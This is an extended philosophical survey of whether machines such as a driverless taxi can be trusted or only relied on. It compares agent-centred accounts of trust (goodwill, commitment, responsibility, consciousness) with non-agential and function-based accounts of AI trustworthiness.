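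Katherine Hawley (2014) replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Kant had made no commitment to be punctual, so his neighbours neither trusted nor distrusted him to be. Hawley's account also allows a passenger to trust a human taxi driver who dislikes her, because he committed to driving her home when he took the fare.

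Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, groups these theories under the formula "reliance + agential capacities". They all imply that someone who says she trusts her car's engine to start is either speaking metaphorically or attributing capacities to the engine that it lacks.

### Applying these accounts to machines

Ryan criticized the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which in 2019 called for "trustworthy AI" and applied the word "trustworthy" to the technology as well as the people behind it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, also objected to the phrase. Ryan lists five features of trust: the trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and has a view of its motive. He grants that an AI system can be competent and that people can have confidence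 in it and be vulnerable to it, but he denies that it can betray anyone or have the right kind of motive.

What Ryan calls rational accounts of trust ignore motive and treat trust as a prediction. AI systems qualify for trust on these accounts, but he thinks the accounts describe reliance rather than trust. What he calls affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, require goodwill, which he says AI lacks because it cannot consciously feel anything. Normative accounts require a trustee whom others can fittingly blame, and he says AI systems cannot bear responsibility. He adds that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages people to think of machines as human, and shifts responsibility away from the firms that build and use them.

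Joshua Hatherley (2020) drew the same distinction in medicine, arguing that doctors and patients can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He also argued that a patient who has to rely on such a system may have less trust in her relationship with her clinicians. Pepijn Al argued from the purpose of trust. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of his 2022 article, he says that trust tells another person "I'm counting on you" and gives a trustworthy person an extra reason to come through. Trust therefore reduces the vulnerability of depending on other people, whereas trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down.

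These writers agree that people can rely on machines but not trust them, though they give different reasons. The following version of the argument centers on consciousness.

1. If one party trusts another, the trustee can betray the trustor and not just disappoint her.
2. Only something that can have goodwill or commitments, or bear responsibility, can betray anyone.
3. Only a conscious being can have goodwill or commitments, or bear responsibility.
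4. Machines are not conscious.
5. Therefore, people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Giubilini comes close to stating the whole argument. He says that being ready to feel betrayed by something seems to presuppose holding it responsible, which means counting it among "autonomous and conscious agents".

Trust is an attitude, and people can have attitudes that do not fit their objects. A passenger might sincerely believe that the taxi is fond of her and feel betrayed if it braked too late. Giubilini accepts that people trust pets and cars to the extent that they think of them as human, while Ryan calls such trust misplaced. Neither would say that the passenger merely relies on the taxi. The argument therefore works best as a claim that trusting a machine is a mistake, one that nobody who understands what a machine is can make. Viehoff marks the distinction between having trust and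 having it correctly by asking whether a thing is "trust-apt", that is, whether assessments of trust can correctly apply to it.

### Does trust need the possibility of betrayal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the first premise almost as a rule, though it notes some disagreement from O'Neil (2012). Support for the premise comes from pairs of cases in which reliance is the same but trust seems to differ. Ryan borrows one from Nancy Potter, in which an employer with sexist attitudes treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him and would be disappointed if he stopped, but they do not trust him, so he cannot betray them.

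In Russell Hardin's theory, trust does not require openness to betrayal. He holds that A trusts B when A thinks B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously, usually because B wants their relationship to continue. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) describes this as "the encapsulation of the trustor's interests in those of the trustee". If B fails, then A has misjudged B's interests. A may well resent the failure, but her trust consisted in an expectation about B's interests, which she can have without being open to betrayal.

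Ryan replies that any such theory is about reliance. He points out, following Onora O'Neill, that people sign peace treaties and grant amnesties to those who have broken faith before, so trust cannot be a prediction from past behaviour. This is a good objection to a theory that looks only at track records, but not to Hardin's, because Hardin can say that a former enemy now has more to gain from peace. Hardin can also agree about the employer, who treats his staff well to avoid a penalty and has no interest of his own in how they fare. Hardin's theory therefore gives the staff no reason to trust him either.

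Hardin's way of rejecting the first premise does not show that the passenger can trust the taxi itself, however. On his theory, she can trust the company, which has an interest in keeping her business, but she can only predict what the car will do, because it has no such interest. A theory on which people can trust the car must also drop the reference to the trustee's interests, as Gambetta does by defining trust as a level of subjective probability. C. Thi Nguyen, Philip Nickel, and Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp have defended other theories on which people can literally trust machines.

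The line between betrayal and disappointment is also less sharp than the first premise suggests. Baier says that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and being let down is milder than being betrayed. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story about a future car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani tells the robot to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, but it refuses and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani says that he felt let down by the robot but that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since its software left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani was only disappointed. Someone who took Tavani's feeling at face value could conclude instead that a machine can let people down, and that this is enough for trust on Baier's milder wording.

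Baier insists that infants trust their parents, and that no theory of trust should require concepts a small child does not have. An infant has no concept of betrayal and cannot believe that its mother has a commitment. The first premise still holds, because a parent can betray a child who does not understand betrayal. But Hawley's account requires a belief about commitment, so it seems to fit only older trustors.

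### What it takes to betray someone

The second premise lists several capacities because the theories differ on which one matters. This makes the premise easier to accept, since anyone who thinks that the case of the trickster's victim or the sullen taxi driver shows goodwill to be the wrong test can appeal to commitment or responsibility instead. But it also makes the third premise harder to defend, because a defender must show that each of these capacities requires consciousness.

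Al prefers a different capacity, which he calls responsiveness to trust. He says a hospital whose staff were indifferent to the trust placed in them would not be trustworthy, even if it delivered perfect care. He applies the same test to navigation and recommendation systems. YouTube's algorithm does not recommend better videos to people who trust it, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn does not change the routes it suggests later.

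This contrast is less clear for chatbots. A user's words are a chatbot's input, so it may answer more carefully if she writes that she is counting on it to get her mother's medicine doses right. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so complaints have some effect on later versions. Al could reply that a good friend treats trust as a reason, whereas a chatbot's output only varies with its input. But he also says that dogs can be trustworthy, and a guide dog probably does not regard its owner's trust as a reason. He asks only that the dog respond to trust in some way that a parrot talking on command does not. A definition that includes the dog but excludes the chatbot has to require more than sensitivity to what people say and less than an understanding of trust, and it is hard to say what that would be.

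The driverless taxi is an easier case because it drives the same way whether or not the passenger trusts it. By Al's test, she only relies on it.

### Do goodwill, commitment and responsibility need consciousness?

The case for the third premise is strongest for goodwill. Ryan argues, citing Nahmias and colleagues, that if an agent cannot consciously feel anything, it is hard to see how anything could matter to it. A car may take corners gently for a passenger who has reported a bad back, but on this argument her pain does not matter to the car. Someone who thinks that goodwill means caring about a person, and that caring is partly a feeling, has good reason to accept this argument.

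Ryan makes a different argument about responsibility. Andreas Matthias claimed in 2004 that it can be unfair to blame the makers of machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what such machines do. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in its car's software, and that firms that expect to pay for harm will take more care. This shows that firms should be held responsible for their cars, but not that a machine could never share the blame. A careless driver and the employer who overworked him can both be to blame for one collision. Nor does Ryan mention consciousness in this argument. The best reason for doubting that a driverless taxi could be responsible is that it does not understand what it has done, and it would take a further argument to show that understanding requires conscious experience.

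Commitment is the hardest of the three to tie to consciousness. One argument starts from John Searle's view that only conscious beings have genuine intentionality, or thoughts that are really about something. If that is right, a machine that is not conscious cannot mean anything by a promise. But many researchers explain behaviour by beliefs and desires without assuming consciousness. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives the example of comparative psychology, in which scientists explain insects, and sometimes even plants and bacteria, in psychological terms while leaving open whether any of them have experiences. The paper separates "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend little on how a system is built, from "deep" ones, which depend on it more. It suggests that it may be reasonable to attribute states like belief and desire to language models in a limited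 way. If intentions are similarly shallow, a machine might form one without experiencing anything. It is still unclear whether the machine could then be committed, because a commitment also gives someone else a right to complain when it goes unmet.

Firms and states are the most direct counterexample to the third premise. People say they trust a hospital or distrust a government, and Baier counts "artificial" persons such as firms and nations among possible trustees. Hardly anyone thinks an airline has experiences of its own, yet it can make a commitment and break it. Ryan considers an example from Margaret Walker, in which a passenger resents an airline for poor service without resenting any member of its staff.

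A defender of the premise can say that trust in a firm is really trust in the people who work there, all of whom are conscious. Ryan reports that some philosophers take this position, while others hold that people can trust an organisation in its own right. The reply is plausible for a corner shop but less so for an airline, whose passengers know none of its employees and would go on trusting it if all of them were replaced. The defender can instead weaken the premise to say that a trustee must either be conscious or consist of conscious members. This still excludes the taxi, but it no longer requires the thing trusted to have experiences itself.

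Buechner and Tavani (2011) argued that the groups people can trust include networks of humans and artificial agents. Ryan replies that users of the online marketplace eBay rely on the website and its algorithms to work properly, but trust the company and its employees to treat them fairly. Trusting a whole doesn't entail trusting each of its parts, just as a passenger can trust an airline without trusting the man who loads her suitcase. This seems right, and it applies equally to a taxi service, which customers can trust without trusting its cars.

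Dogs and infants show that consciousness is not sufficient for being an object of trust. Nearly everyone agrees that both have experiences, but nobody expects a baby to keep a promise. In Ryan's example, a man who comes home to find that his dog has torn up the couch can justly feel only disappointment. Al disagrees with Ryan about dogs, but because they respond to trust, not simply because they are conscious. These cases do not refute the third premise, which is only that consciousness is necessary. But they show that making the taxi conscious would not be enough to make it a possible object of trust, since a taxi that was conscious only in the way a dog is could not owe anyone a safe journey.

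For Dorsch and Deroy, the missing capacity is moral rationality, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. They draw on Allan Gibbard's distinction between following a rule and being guided by a norm. An agent can be guided by a norm through emotions that move it to comply, as when two dogs meet on neutral ground and go through a regular ritual, or through concepts that let it represent the norm as a norm, as when people decide that stealing is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy hold that current AI has neither the emotions nor the concepts. Emotion, they say, requires an internal state that the agent must regulate to survive, and they explicitly avoid appealing to feelings. They allow that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, might describe an artificial equivalent. Their objection to trusting machines therefore does not depend on whether machines have phenomenal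 consciousness.

The table sets out what each author asks of a trustee.

| Author | What the trustee needs | Whether consciousness is required |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Goodwill towards the trustor | Not part of the account, which admits firms and nations |
| Jones | Goodwill, and being moved by the trustor's dependence | Ryan reads it this way |
| Holton | Being a fitting target of the participant stance | Giubilini reads it this way |
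| Hawley | A commitment | Not part of the definition |
| Ryan | Goodwill or responsibility, depending on the theory | For goodwill, yes; for responsibility, he gives other reasons |
| Giubilini | Enough autonomy and consciousness to be responsible | Yes |
| Al | Responsiveness to trust | Not mentioned as a condition |
| Dorsch and Deroy | Moral rationality, through emotions or concepts | Not as a separate condition |

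Viehoff states the requirement most strongly. In setting out the case for the orthodox view, he says that feelings of betrayal are warranted only towards "phenomenally conscious agents", and perhaps only towards humans. He then turns to rival views, and defends neither side outright.

### Are machines conscious?

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and few if any experts agreed. By February 2026, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* described experts as "deeply divided" over AI mentality, and listed whether AI systems can have conscious experience among the unresolved issues behind the division. The paper does not claim that any current system is conscious, and sets the question aside to discuss belief and desire.

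This disagreement is not evidence that machines have experiences. The transcripts that Lemoine released included claims by LaMDA to feel "happy or sad at times", but a system trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Still, the disagreement means that the fourth premise needs support that it did not seem to need when people were thinking only of calculators and lifts. Giubilini expects the disagreement to continue, because settling it would require people to agree on what consciousness is, and he thinks they never will. If he is right, nobody who bases the argument on consciousness can be sure of its conclusion.

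Uncertainty about whether a machine is conscious also varies from one machine to another. The argument over consciousness has mostly concerned language models, which produce first-person statements about themselves. The software that steers a driverless taxi produces none, and a passenger has little reason to wonder whether it has experiences. She might start to wonder if the company added a chatbot to greet her and discuss the route, even though the steering would be the same.

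An opponent of trust in machines can avoid the problem by leaving out consciousness and replacing the third and fourth premises with the claim that no current machine has goodwill or commitments, or bears responsibility. This is roughly Al's position and that of Ryan's normative argument. It is easier to defend, but it has to be rechecked as machines change. Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and said that general AI was still speculative. Chatbots have since become far less narrow than the systems he discussed in 2020. His point that firms should answer for their products applies equally to chatbots, but his description of AI reactions as "pre-defined and programmed" fits them less well than it fits a simpler machine such as a lift.

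### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy agree that people cannot trust a machine in the moral sense, but argue that they don't need to. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives telephone reports of child mistreatment a score out of 20. The score estimates the long-term chance that child welfare services will become involved with the family. If it is above a certain threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate. A wrong score can harm the child or the parents, so everyone concerned is vulnerable to the tool.

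They then ask whether a morally rational tool would make anyone safer. If a person of perfect character produced the scores instead, the screener would still not know which were accurate, because good character does not include knowledge of what predicts mistreatment. If the tool had emotions and reported that fear rather than sadness lay behind a score of 15, she would still have to find out what the fear was about. She needs to know when to follow the tool and when to overrule it, which requires calibration rather than trust.

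Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool should show how reliable each score is and why. A score of 18 with 80% confidence deserves more weight than the same score with 20% confidence. The explanation might include a parent's recent drug charge and the fact that confidence would drop to 20% without it. They cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust in an AI system. In the same experiments, better calibration alone was not enough to make people's decisions more accurate.

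The F1 score, one of the measures Dorsch and Deroy suggest, cannot help a screener tell an 80% case from a 20% case. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. If a tool flags 100 calls, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 real cases, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. That score describes the tool's record over the whole set of cases, so it is the same for every call. The screener needs a separate probability for each call. Dorsch and Deroy note that some algorithms, including the kind used in the Allegheny tool, supply such probabilities.

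Probabilities can be well calibrated even if a tool predicts the wrong thing. The tool's score rises as more allegations come in, and parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. The tool may then correctly predict that child welfare services will be involved, although nobody has hurt the child. People at the agency decided what the tool should predict, so a family has to depend on their judgement and good faith as well as on the tool's accuracy. Dorsch and Deroy's argument shows that the tool does not need to be morally trustworthy, but people still have reason to ask whether the agency is.

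They also limit the argument to systems trained on data with known correct answers. They say that trust between people is most useful where there is no record to go on. Someone who lets her partner cut her hair for the first time cannot rely on his skill, since he has almost none, but she knows he will be careful because he cares how she would feel. A driverless taxi has a record on ordinary streets, and there a reliability figure may be all that a passenger needs. But it will sometimes meet something unlike anything in its training, such as a flooded underpass or a street full of carnival floats. Although the car cannot care how its passenger would feel, its designers can program it to slow down and stop when it does not recognise what is ahead, which is most of what a passenger would want from a careful novice.

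## Accounts on which a machine can be trusted

On non-agential accounts, a passenger can literally trust a driverless taxi as well as rely on it, even if it has no goodwill, commitments or mind. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe the difficulty for these accounts. If trusting a machine only means expecting it to perform well, a trustworthy machine is just a reliable one. If trust depends on the trustee's goodwill, calling a machine trustworthy seems to treat it as a kind of thing it isn't. A non-agential account therefore has to add something to reliance that does not require the taxi to care about anyone. Some accounts refer to the passenger's state of mind, others to the people who built the car, and one to the car's purpose.

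### Trust as not asking questions

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, compares two climbers. A novice halfway up a wall depends on her rope for her life. She may have read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but she keeps worrying. An experienced climber using the same rope does not think about it and concentrates on the climb. Both rely on the rope and may have the same evidence about it, but Nguyen says only the experienced climber fully trusts it. He cites Arno Ilgner's method for teaching this trust, in which novices repeatedly jump off from a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them.

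On Nguyen's definition, to trust X to do something is to "have an attitude of not questioning" that X will do it. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do it with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen models this on Holton's theory of willpower, in which a resolution combines an intention with a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Someone who has resolved to run every morning does not reconsider when it drizzles. Trust similarly disposes people not to reconsider their reliance on things outside themselves. This saves attention, since nobody can keep checking everything they depend on.

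The second disposition separates trust from distraction. Suppose a phone call keeps the passenger from wondering about the taxi, but any bump in the road would start her wondering. Nguyen would say that she neither trusts nor distrusts it. She trusts it if she would shrug off the bump, and distrusts it if she worries at every junction. Even if she trusts the taxi, smoke from the bonnet could make her question it, because the disposition gives way to strong enough evidence. She can also trust it while asking general questions about reliability. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how often memory fails but never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. An engineer who studies sensor failures could likewise trust the taxi that drives her home.

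Nguyen thinks much of our trust in people is also of this kind. Another driver once swerved across a narrow highway and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have rated their goodwill the same, but he could no longer drive without suspicion. He describes this as losing his trust in them. If he is right, believing in other people's goodwill is not enough for this kind of trust. The story is less of a problem for Jones, who thinks trust is partly a feeling and could say that Nguyen had lost his optimism.

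Nguyen accepts Baier's view that a readiness to speak of betrayal is a sign of trust, which invites the obvious objection that a rope cannot betray anyone. In reply, he quotes an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground. He points out that people also feel betrayed by their own hands or memory, which have made them no promises, because these are part of how they think and act. A person who stops questioning an external thing builds it into her activity in much the same way, and if it fails she feels alienated from something that had been working as part of her. Nguyen calls this attitude the "integrative stance", in contrast to Holton's participant stance, and says it explains why he would react more sharply if his car's steering failed than if a bookshelf collapsed.

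But the bookshelf shows that a person can trust something by Nguyen's definition without showing his sign of trust. Most people never question whether a shelf will hold their books, and they would dismiss a passing doubt about it, so by the definition they trust it. Yet Nguyen says that its collapse would leave him only "deeply annoyed". The taxi may be a similar case. A taxi passenger just sits there, unlike a driver, whose steering wheel extends her own movements. The passenger might never question the taxi and still be only annoyed when it strands her.

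Nguyen can reply that we integrate objects into our activity to different degrees, so we react more strongly to some failures than to others. He also describes the reaction to a failing part as a type of betrayal, or at least a "close neighbor" of it. This is plausible, but it concedes something to those who say that nobody can trust a machine. They have in mind the kind of betrayal we can blame the betrayer for, and Nguyen does not claim that simple objects are open to moral criticism.

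Nguyen doubts some philosophers' reply that talk of trusting the ground is only a metaphor. He adds that even a metaphor would need explaining, since people choose the word "trust" to describe something more than relying. He accepts that agent-centred accounts describe one form of trust and treats the unquestioning attitude as another. In his view, both extend what a person can do by drawing on things outside herself. Baier could therefore agree that the passenger has an unquestioning attitude towards the taxi and still deny that she trusts it in Baier's sense. To include machines, Nguyen gives up the idea that all trust treats its object as answerable to the person who trusts it.

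Nguyen's definition also leaves open whether the trust is sensible. A passenger who stops questioning an untested taxi after one ride trusts it as fully as one who stops after studying its record. He calls people technologically gullible if they are too quick to build new devices into their lives. He is especially concerned about devices whose workings can change without the user noticing. A software update could change overnight how a taxi balances speed against caution, and a passenger who had stopped questioning it would be unlikely to find out.

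### Simple trust and the problem of monitoring

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) proposes a layered model of trust in both people and AI. The most basic layer is simple trust, a willingness to rely on a trustee without planning to seek further information about it. Simple trust differs from reliance in what the trustor plans to do, so the trustee can be a person, a program or a car. The passenger has simple trust in the taxi if she gets in without planning to check how well it drives.

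Simple trust differs from Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, although both involve leaving the trustee unexamined. A passenger who decides not to look up the taxi's safety record but then worries all the way home has simple trust without the unquestioning attitude. Another passenger, who never worries during a ride but plans to read the company's accident reports every month, has the attitude. Whether she also has simple trust depends on whether the reports count as further information for the current ride or only for future ones.

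Simple trust requires very little of the trustee and may require too little of the trustor. For example, a person could count as trusting a taxi when she plans not to investigate it only because she expects to learn nothing useful. Loi and colleagues' later measure excludes some of these cases by requiring positive stakes.

Emma Gordon (2022), in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust*, challenges the assumption that monitoring and trust conflict. She uses the case of a broken relationship that is later repaired to argue that monitoring can sometimes help people to trust. For example, a man who has lied about money might show his wife their bank statements each month, and over a year of reading them she comes to trust him again. If her trust began only when she stopped reading, it would be hard to say what had developed during that year.

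One reply is that opening the statements is only a step towards trust. Nguyen says something similar about nervous novices on a climbing rope, who are at an early stage of learning to trust it. This reply fits the first months of the marriage better than the last. By December the wife may open the statements out of habit, without any doubt, and it would be odd to say that she can't trust her husband until she cancels the arrangement.

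Nguyen's account can allow for this, because it concerns questioning rather than checking. Someone can carry out a check without wondering about the result, as climbers do when they inspect each other's knots before every climb. Simple trust is harder to reconcile with this case, because planning to read the statements is planning to get information, whatever the wife feels about it. Its defenders could say that she no longer reads them to find out about her husband.

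Neither reply covers people who check because they have a real but small doubt. Two airline pilots may read each instrument setting back to each other because each knows that even excellent pilots make mistakes. They seem to trust each other, yet the checks serve a purpose. One could say that each trusts the other to be competent and honest, but not infallible. Similarly, a passenger who glances up at each junction may trust the taxi to handle ordinary traffic but be looking out for the rare cyclist who does something strange.

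### Trusting the people behind the machine

Philip Nickel's *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (2022) describes trust in medical AI as a relationship between clinicians, an AI application and the practitioners who develop it. Clinicians trust the application by giving it discretionary authority over medical questions, so they treat its answer as more than just another piece of evidence. The practitioners invite this trust and so take on commitments to the clinicians. Nickel sketches a view on which the practitioners themselves exercise the authority through the application, so he need not say that anyone trusts the application itself.

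Giving someone discretion goes beyond relying on them, as in Baier's example of the babysitter. On this account, the taxi passenger lets the car decide when to brake and which way to go, and the company invited her to do so. If the car runs a red light, she can blame the company for failing to honour its invitation. This explains her resentment without attributing to the car anything it lacks.

Nguyen rejects Sanford Goldberg's similar suggestion that the betrayal a user feels when her phone fails is really directed at the manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of falls, not what the manufacturer intended. Nguyen adds that the makers of some machine-learning systems do not understand how those systems work. The old rope is a good counterexample to the claim that all trust in artefacts is trust in their makers. It works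 less well against Nickel, because a taxi company inspects its cars, updates their software and keeps inviting people to ride in them.

Machine-learning systems raise another difficulty for accounts that blame the designer. According to *Trustworthy AI*, a paper on machine learning, especially in medicine, such systems make "strange errors" that our usual ways of judging culpability can't adequately handle. The paper recommends compensating people harmed by these errors without having to find someone to blame. For example, a self-driving taxi that mistook a reflection in a shop window for an open road might injure a passenger even though everyone at the company had taken reasonable care.

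Nickel's account can handle failures that a company could not have foreseen if inviting trust commits the company to answering for them. Shops sometimes make this kind of commitment, as when they guarantee a kettle against all defects. The passenger's complaint would then be that the company broke its guarantee, not that it was careless or showed ill will. The drawback is that the passenger is then trusting the company rather than the car. Ryan could accept most of this account, because he also thinks that people can trust the firms that make and operate machines.

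In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. They argue that AI systems manifest intentions mediated by technology, which makes it reasonable to trust the systems themselves. They distinguish three aspects of trust, concerning the trustee's reliability, competence and intentions. On this approach, a passenger who asks whether she can trust the taxi is asking how consistently and how well it drives, and what it is set up to achieve. A car that a company has programmed to prefer expensive routes could be reliable and competent, but she would still have reason not to trust it.

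A critic will say that these intentions belong to people. A forged letter carries out its author's intention to deceive, but the forger is the one who deceives and the one people resent. Defenders of the view can reply that a passenger usually knows nothing about the engineers and can judge their intentions only by what the car does. Treating the car as if it had aims may be the best way for her to predict whether it will serve hers. This is a good reason to talk about the car's intentions, but it does not show that the car has any of its own. An agent-centred theorist can therefore still say that any trust the passenger has is in the engineers.

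### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, want an account on which the machine itself is trustworthy, without human intentions standing in for its own. They begin with the lists that governments and companies publish of features trustworthy AI should have, such as safety, fairness and explainability. These lists give no reason for including those features and no guidance on features they leave out. Theories based on goodwill or good character do provide reasons, but Simion and Kelp find them too focused on human beings. We can judge whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without knowing whether it has a psychology.

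They also consider adapting Hawley's theory by treating a machine's design as the source of its commitments. A program for detecting cancer might contain a line that makes it crash whenever it encounters a common kind of tumour. The program would keep its commitments by working as designed, but nobody would call it trustworthy. On Hawley's theory, people can also be trustworthy by making few commitments. A self-driving car that refused every request to drive to City Hall would break no commitment, but it would be absurd to call it more trustworthy than one that accepts such requests and occasionally fails.

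Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy the trustee, and the context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. They argue that machines have obligations because machines have functions, and a thing with a function can work as it should or fail to. A heart, for example, should pump blood, and it is malfunctioning if it doesn't.

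An artefact can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function is what earlier things of its type did that benefited people and so helps explain why the type still exists. Cutting is normally a knife's function in both senses. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. The cancer program that crashes therefore fails to meet its obligations, because programs of its type still exist partly thanks to their ability to recognise tumours.

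The account also explains why a feature belongs on the list in one case and not in another. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why they were refused a mortgage. A diagnostic program may not have to be explainable to patients, since most of them could not follow the explanation.

On this account, a driverless taxi is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to carry people safely, since that is what its designers intended and presumably why companies keep making such cars. A passenger who trusts a good taxi is not making a mistake. But the account defines only trustworthiness, so it leaves open what trusting the taxi adds to relying on it.

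In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to four critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) suggest that the difference lies in the type of expectation. They use Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. His co-workers may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to hold him to it. A normative expectation is one that some norm entitles people to have. The passenger can both predict that the taxi will brake for pedestrians and have a normative expectation that it will, because it should brake for them.

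### Whether functions create obligations

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and whose skill at navigating has kept her alive. She has a design function and something like an etiological one, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi therefore questions whether such functions oblige a car's navigation system to navigate.

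Kelp and Simion reply that functional things are obliged to fulfil their functions only when functioning normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody ever installs in a car breaks no obligation. This clarifies their view but does not answer the example, because Choi's navigator could be healthy, awake and sitting in a car, and she would still be free to refuse.

Carter (2023), another critic, gives a better answer in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*. He points out that Simion and Kelp's argument depends only on the kind of norm that applies to hearts. We can accept that human obligations often arise from agreements and other things that machines cannot enter into, and still say that a machine should do what it is for. On this reading, Choi's navigator fails as a navigator if she refuses, but she does nothing wrong.

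This answer makes it easier to accept that machines have obligations by making those obligations much less like promises. A heart owes its beats to no one and wrongs no one by stopping. If the taxi's obligation to brake is of the same kind, the passenger can say that the car malfunctioned, but not that it betrayed her. The account includes machines by giving up the idea that the trustee owes something to the trustor.

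Kelp and Simion also discuss Fei Song's objection that the account implies that AI can betray us. They do not find this implausible. If being betrayed, as opposed to disappointed, means having a normative expectation let down, then AI can betray people, because norms govern how it should work. But this makes betrayal too common, since a washing machine that stops before the spin cycle also lets down a normative expectation, and few people would say it had betrayed them.

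Kelp and Simion also argue that if machines cannot betray anyone, that counts against theories that tie trust to betrayal. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck that has not passed a safety test in years. A theory that implies they are wrong has to explain the mistake. This is some evidence against agent-centred accounts, as is the fact that English speakers also call data and products trustworthy. But Ryan and others can reply that people use "trust" loosely for reliance in such cases, and that this misleads nobody.

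Kelp and Simion say that some AI systems are much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that patients who do not trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. They conclude that we need an account on which AI can be trustworthy. Their worry about patients is reasonable, but it does not show that such an account is true. A hospital could also persuade patients to rely on a diagnostic system by showing them how often it is right.

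Song proposes that people can trust a network of humans and AI if the humans have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part of it meets these conditions. This is a strong objection to trusting the network on those grounds alone. For example, a taxi service with kind staff and reliable cars might still exclude the poorest districts from its service area.

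Choi's other objection concerns actions that go beyond obligation. Suppose device A is obliged to navigate and device B is not, but B navigates just as dependably. B seems at least as trustworthy as A, although on Simion and Kelp's account its disposition to navigate fulfils no obligation. Choi thinks such cases are possible because a general-purpose AI could acquire useful functions that are neither design functions nor etiological ones.

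Kelp and Simion reply that many philosophers think an obligation lies behind even apparently optional good deeds, although some of these philosophers add that nobody may enforce it. They also compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker every week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but it is not more trustworthy. The sticker example works for machines too, since lending umbrellas to passengers does not make a taxi a more trustworthy driver. The appeal to hidden obligations works less well for machines, because Kelp and Simion derive a machine's obligations from its functions, and Choi has stipulated that navigating is not among B's design or etiological functions.

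### Machines whose functions work against the user

The hardest cases for the account are systems that perform their function exactly but harm their users. Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, which selects videos to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue. Researchers have found that it recommended a disproportionate number of conspiracy videos. If its function is to keep people watching, the account implies that a system that does this as well as possible is maximally trustworthy.

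Carter presents the problem as a dilemma for Simion and Kelp. If they count only functions that aim at accurate representation, such as identifying tumours in images, the recommender does not qualify as trustworthy, but neither does AlphaCode, a system built to write useful computer code. A driverless taxi would presumably be excluded too, since its main job is to move people rather than to represent anything. If they count functions of every kind, the taxi and AlphaCode qualify, but so does the recommender.

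Rune Nyrup presses the second half of this dilemma. A knife's function normally serves the person holding it, so that person can trust a knife that works properly. But many digital systems exist because they serve somebody else's interests at the user's expense. A lender may keep a credit-scoring system that predicts defaults well on average, even if it is often wrong about a small minority of applicants, because those errors cost the lender little. The system fulfils its function, but those applicants have good reason not to trust it.

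Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil obligations but proposes a different source for them. AI systems take over roles that people used to play in social practices such as medical diagnosis. A system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role, given how its arrival changes the practice. A diagnostic program that cannot explain its results may be acceptable if doctors still understand the patient's case well enough to explain it. If doctors depend on the program so heavily that they lose this understanding, the program becomes obliged to explain its results. None of this requires the program to be conscious or morally responsible.

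Under Nyrup's proposal, the norms for the taxi would be based on those for human taxi drivers. A human driver should take a reasonable route and stop if a passenger falls ill, and a driverless car with nobody else on board would have some version of these duties. The passenger could then have a reason to distrust a car that overcharges her, even if the company built it to overcharge and keeps it running for that reason.

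Kelp and Simion respond to the dilemma by counting functions of every kind and accepting the result. They hold that a system is trustworthy with respect to particular tasks. YouTube's recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching, but preventing conspiracy theories is not one of its functions, and it is not trustworthy in that respect. They compare the recommender to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders it. His conduct is abhorrent, but it counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member.

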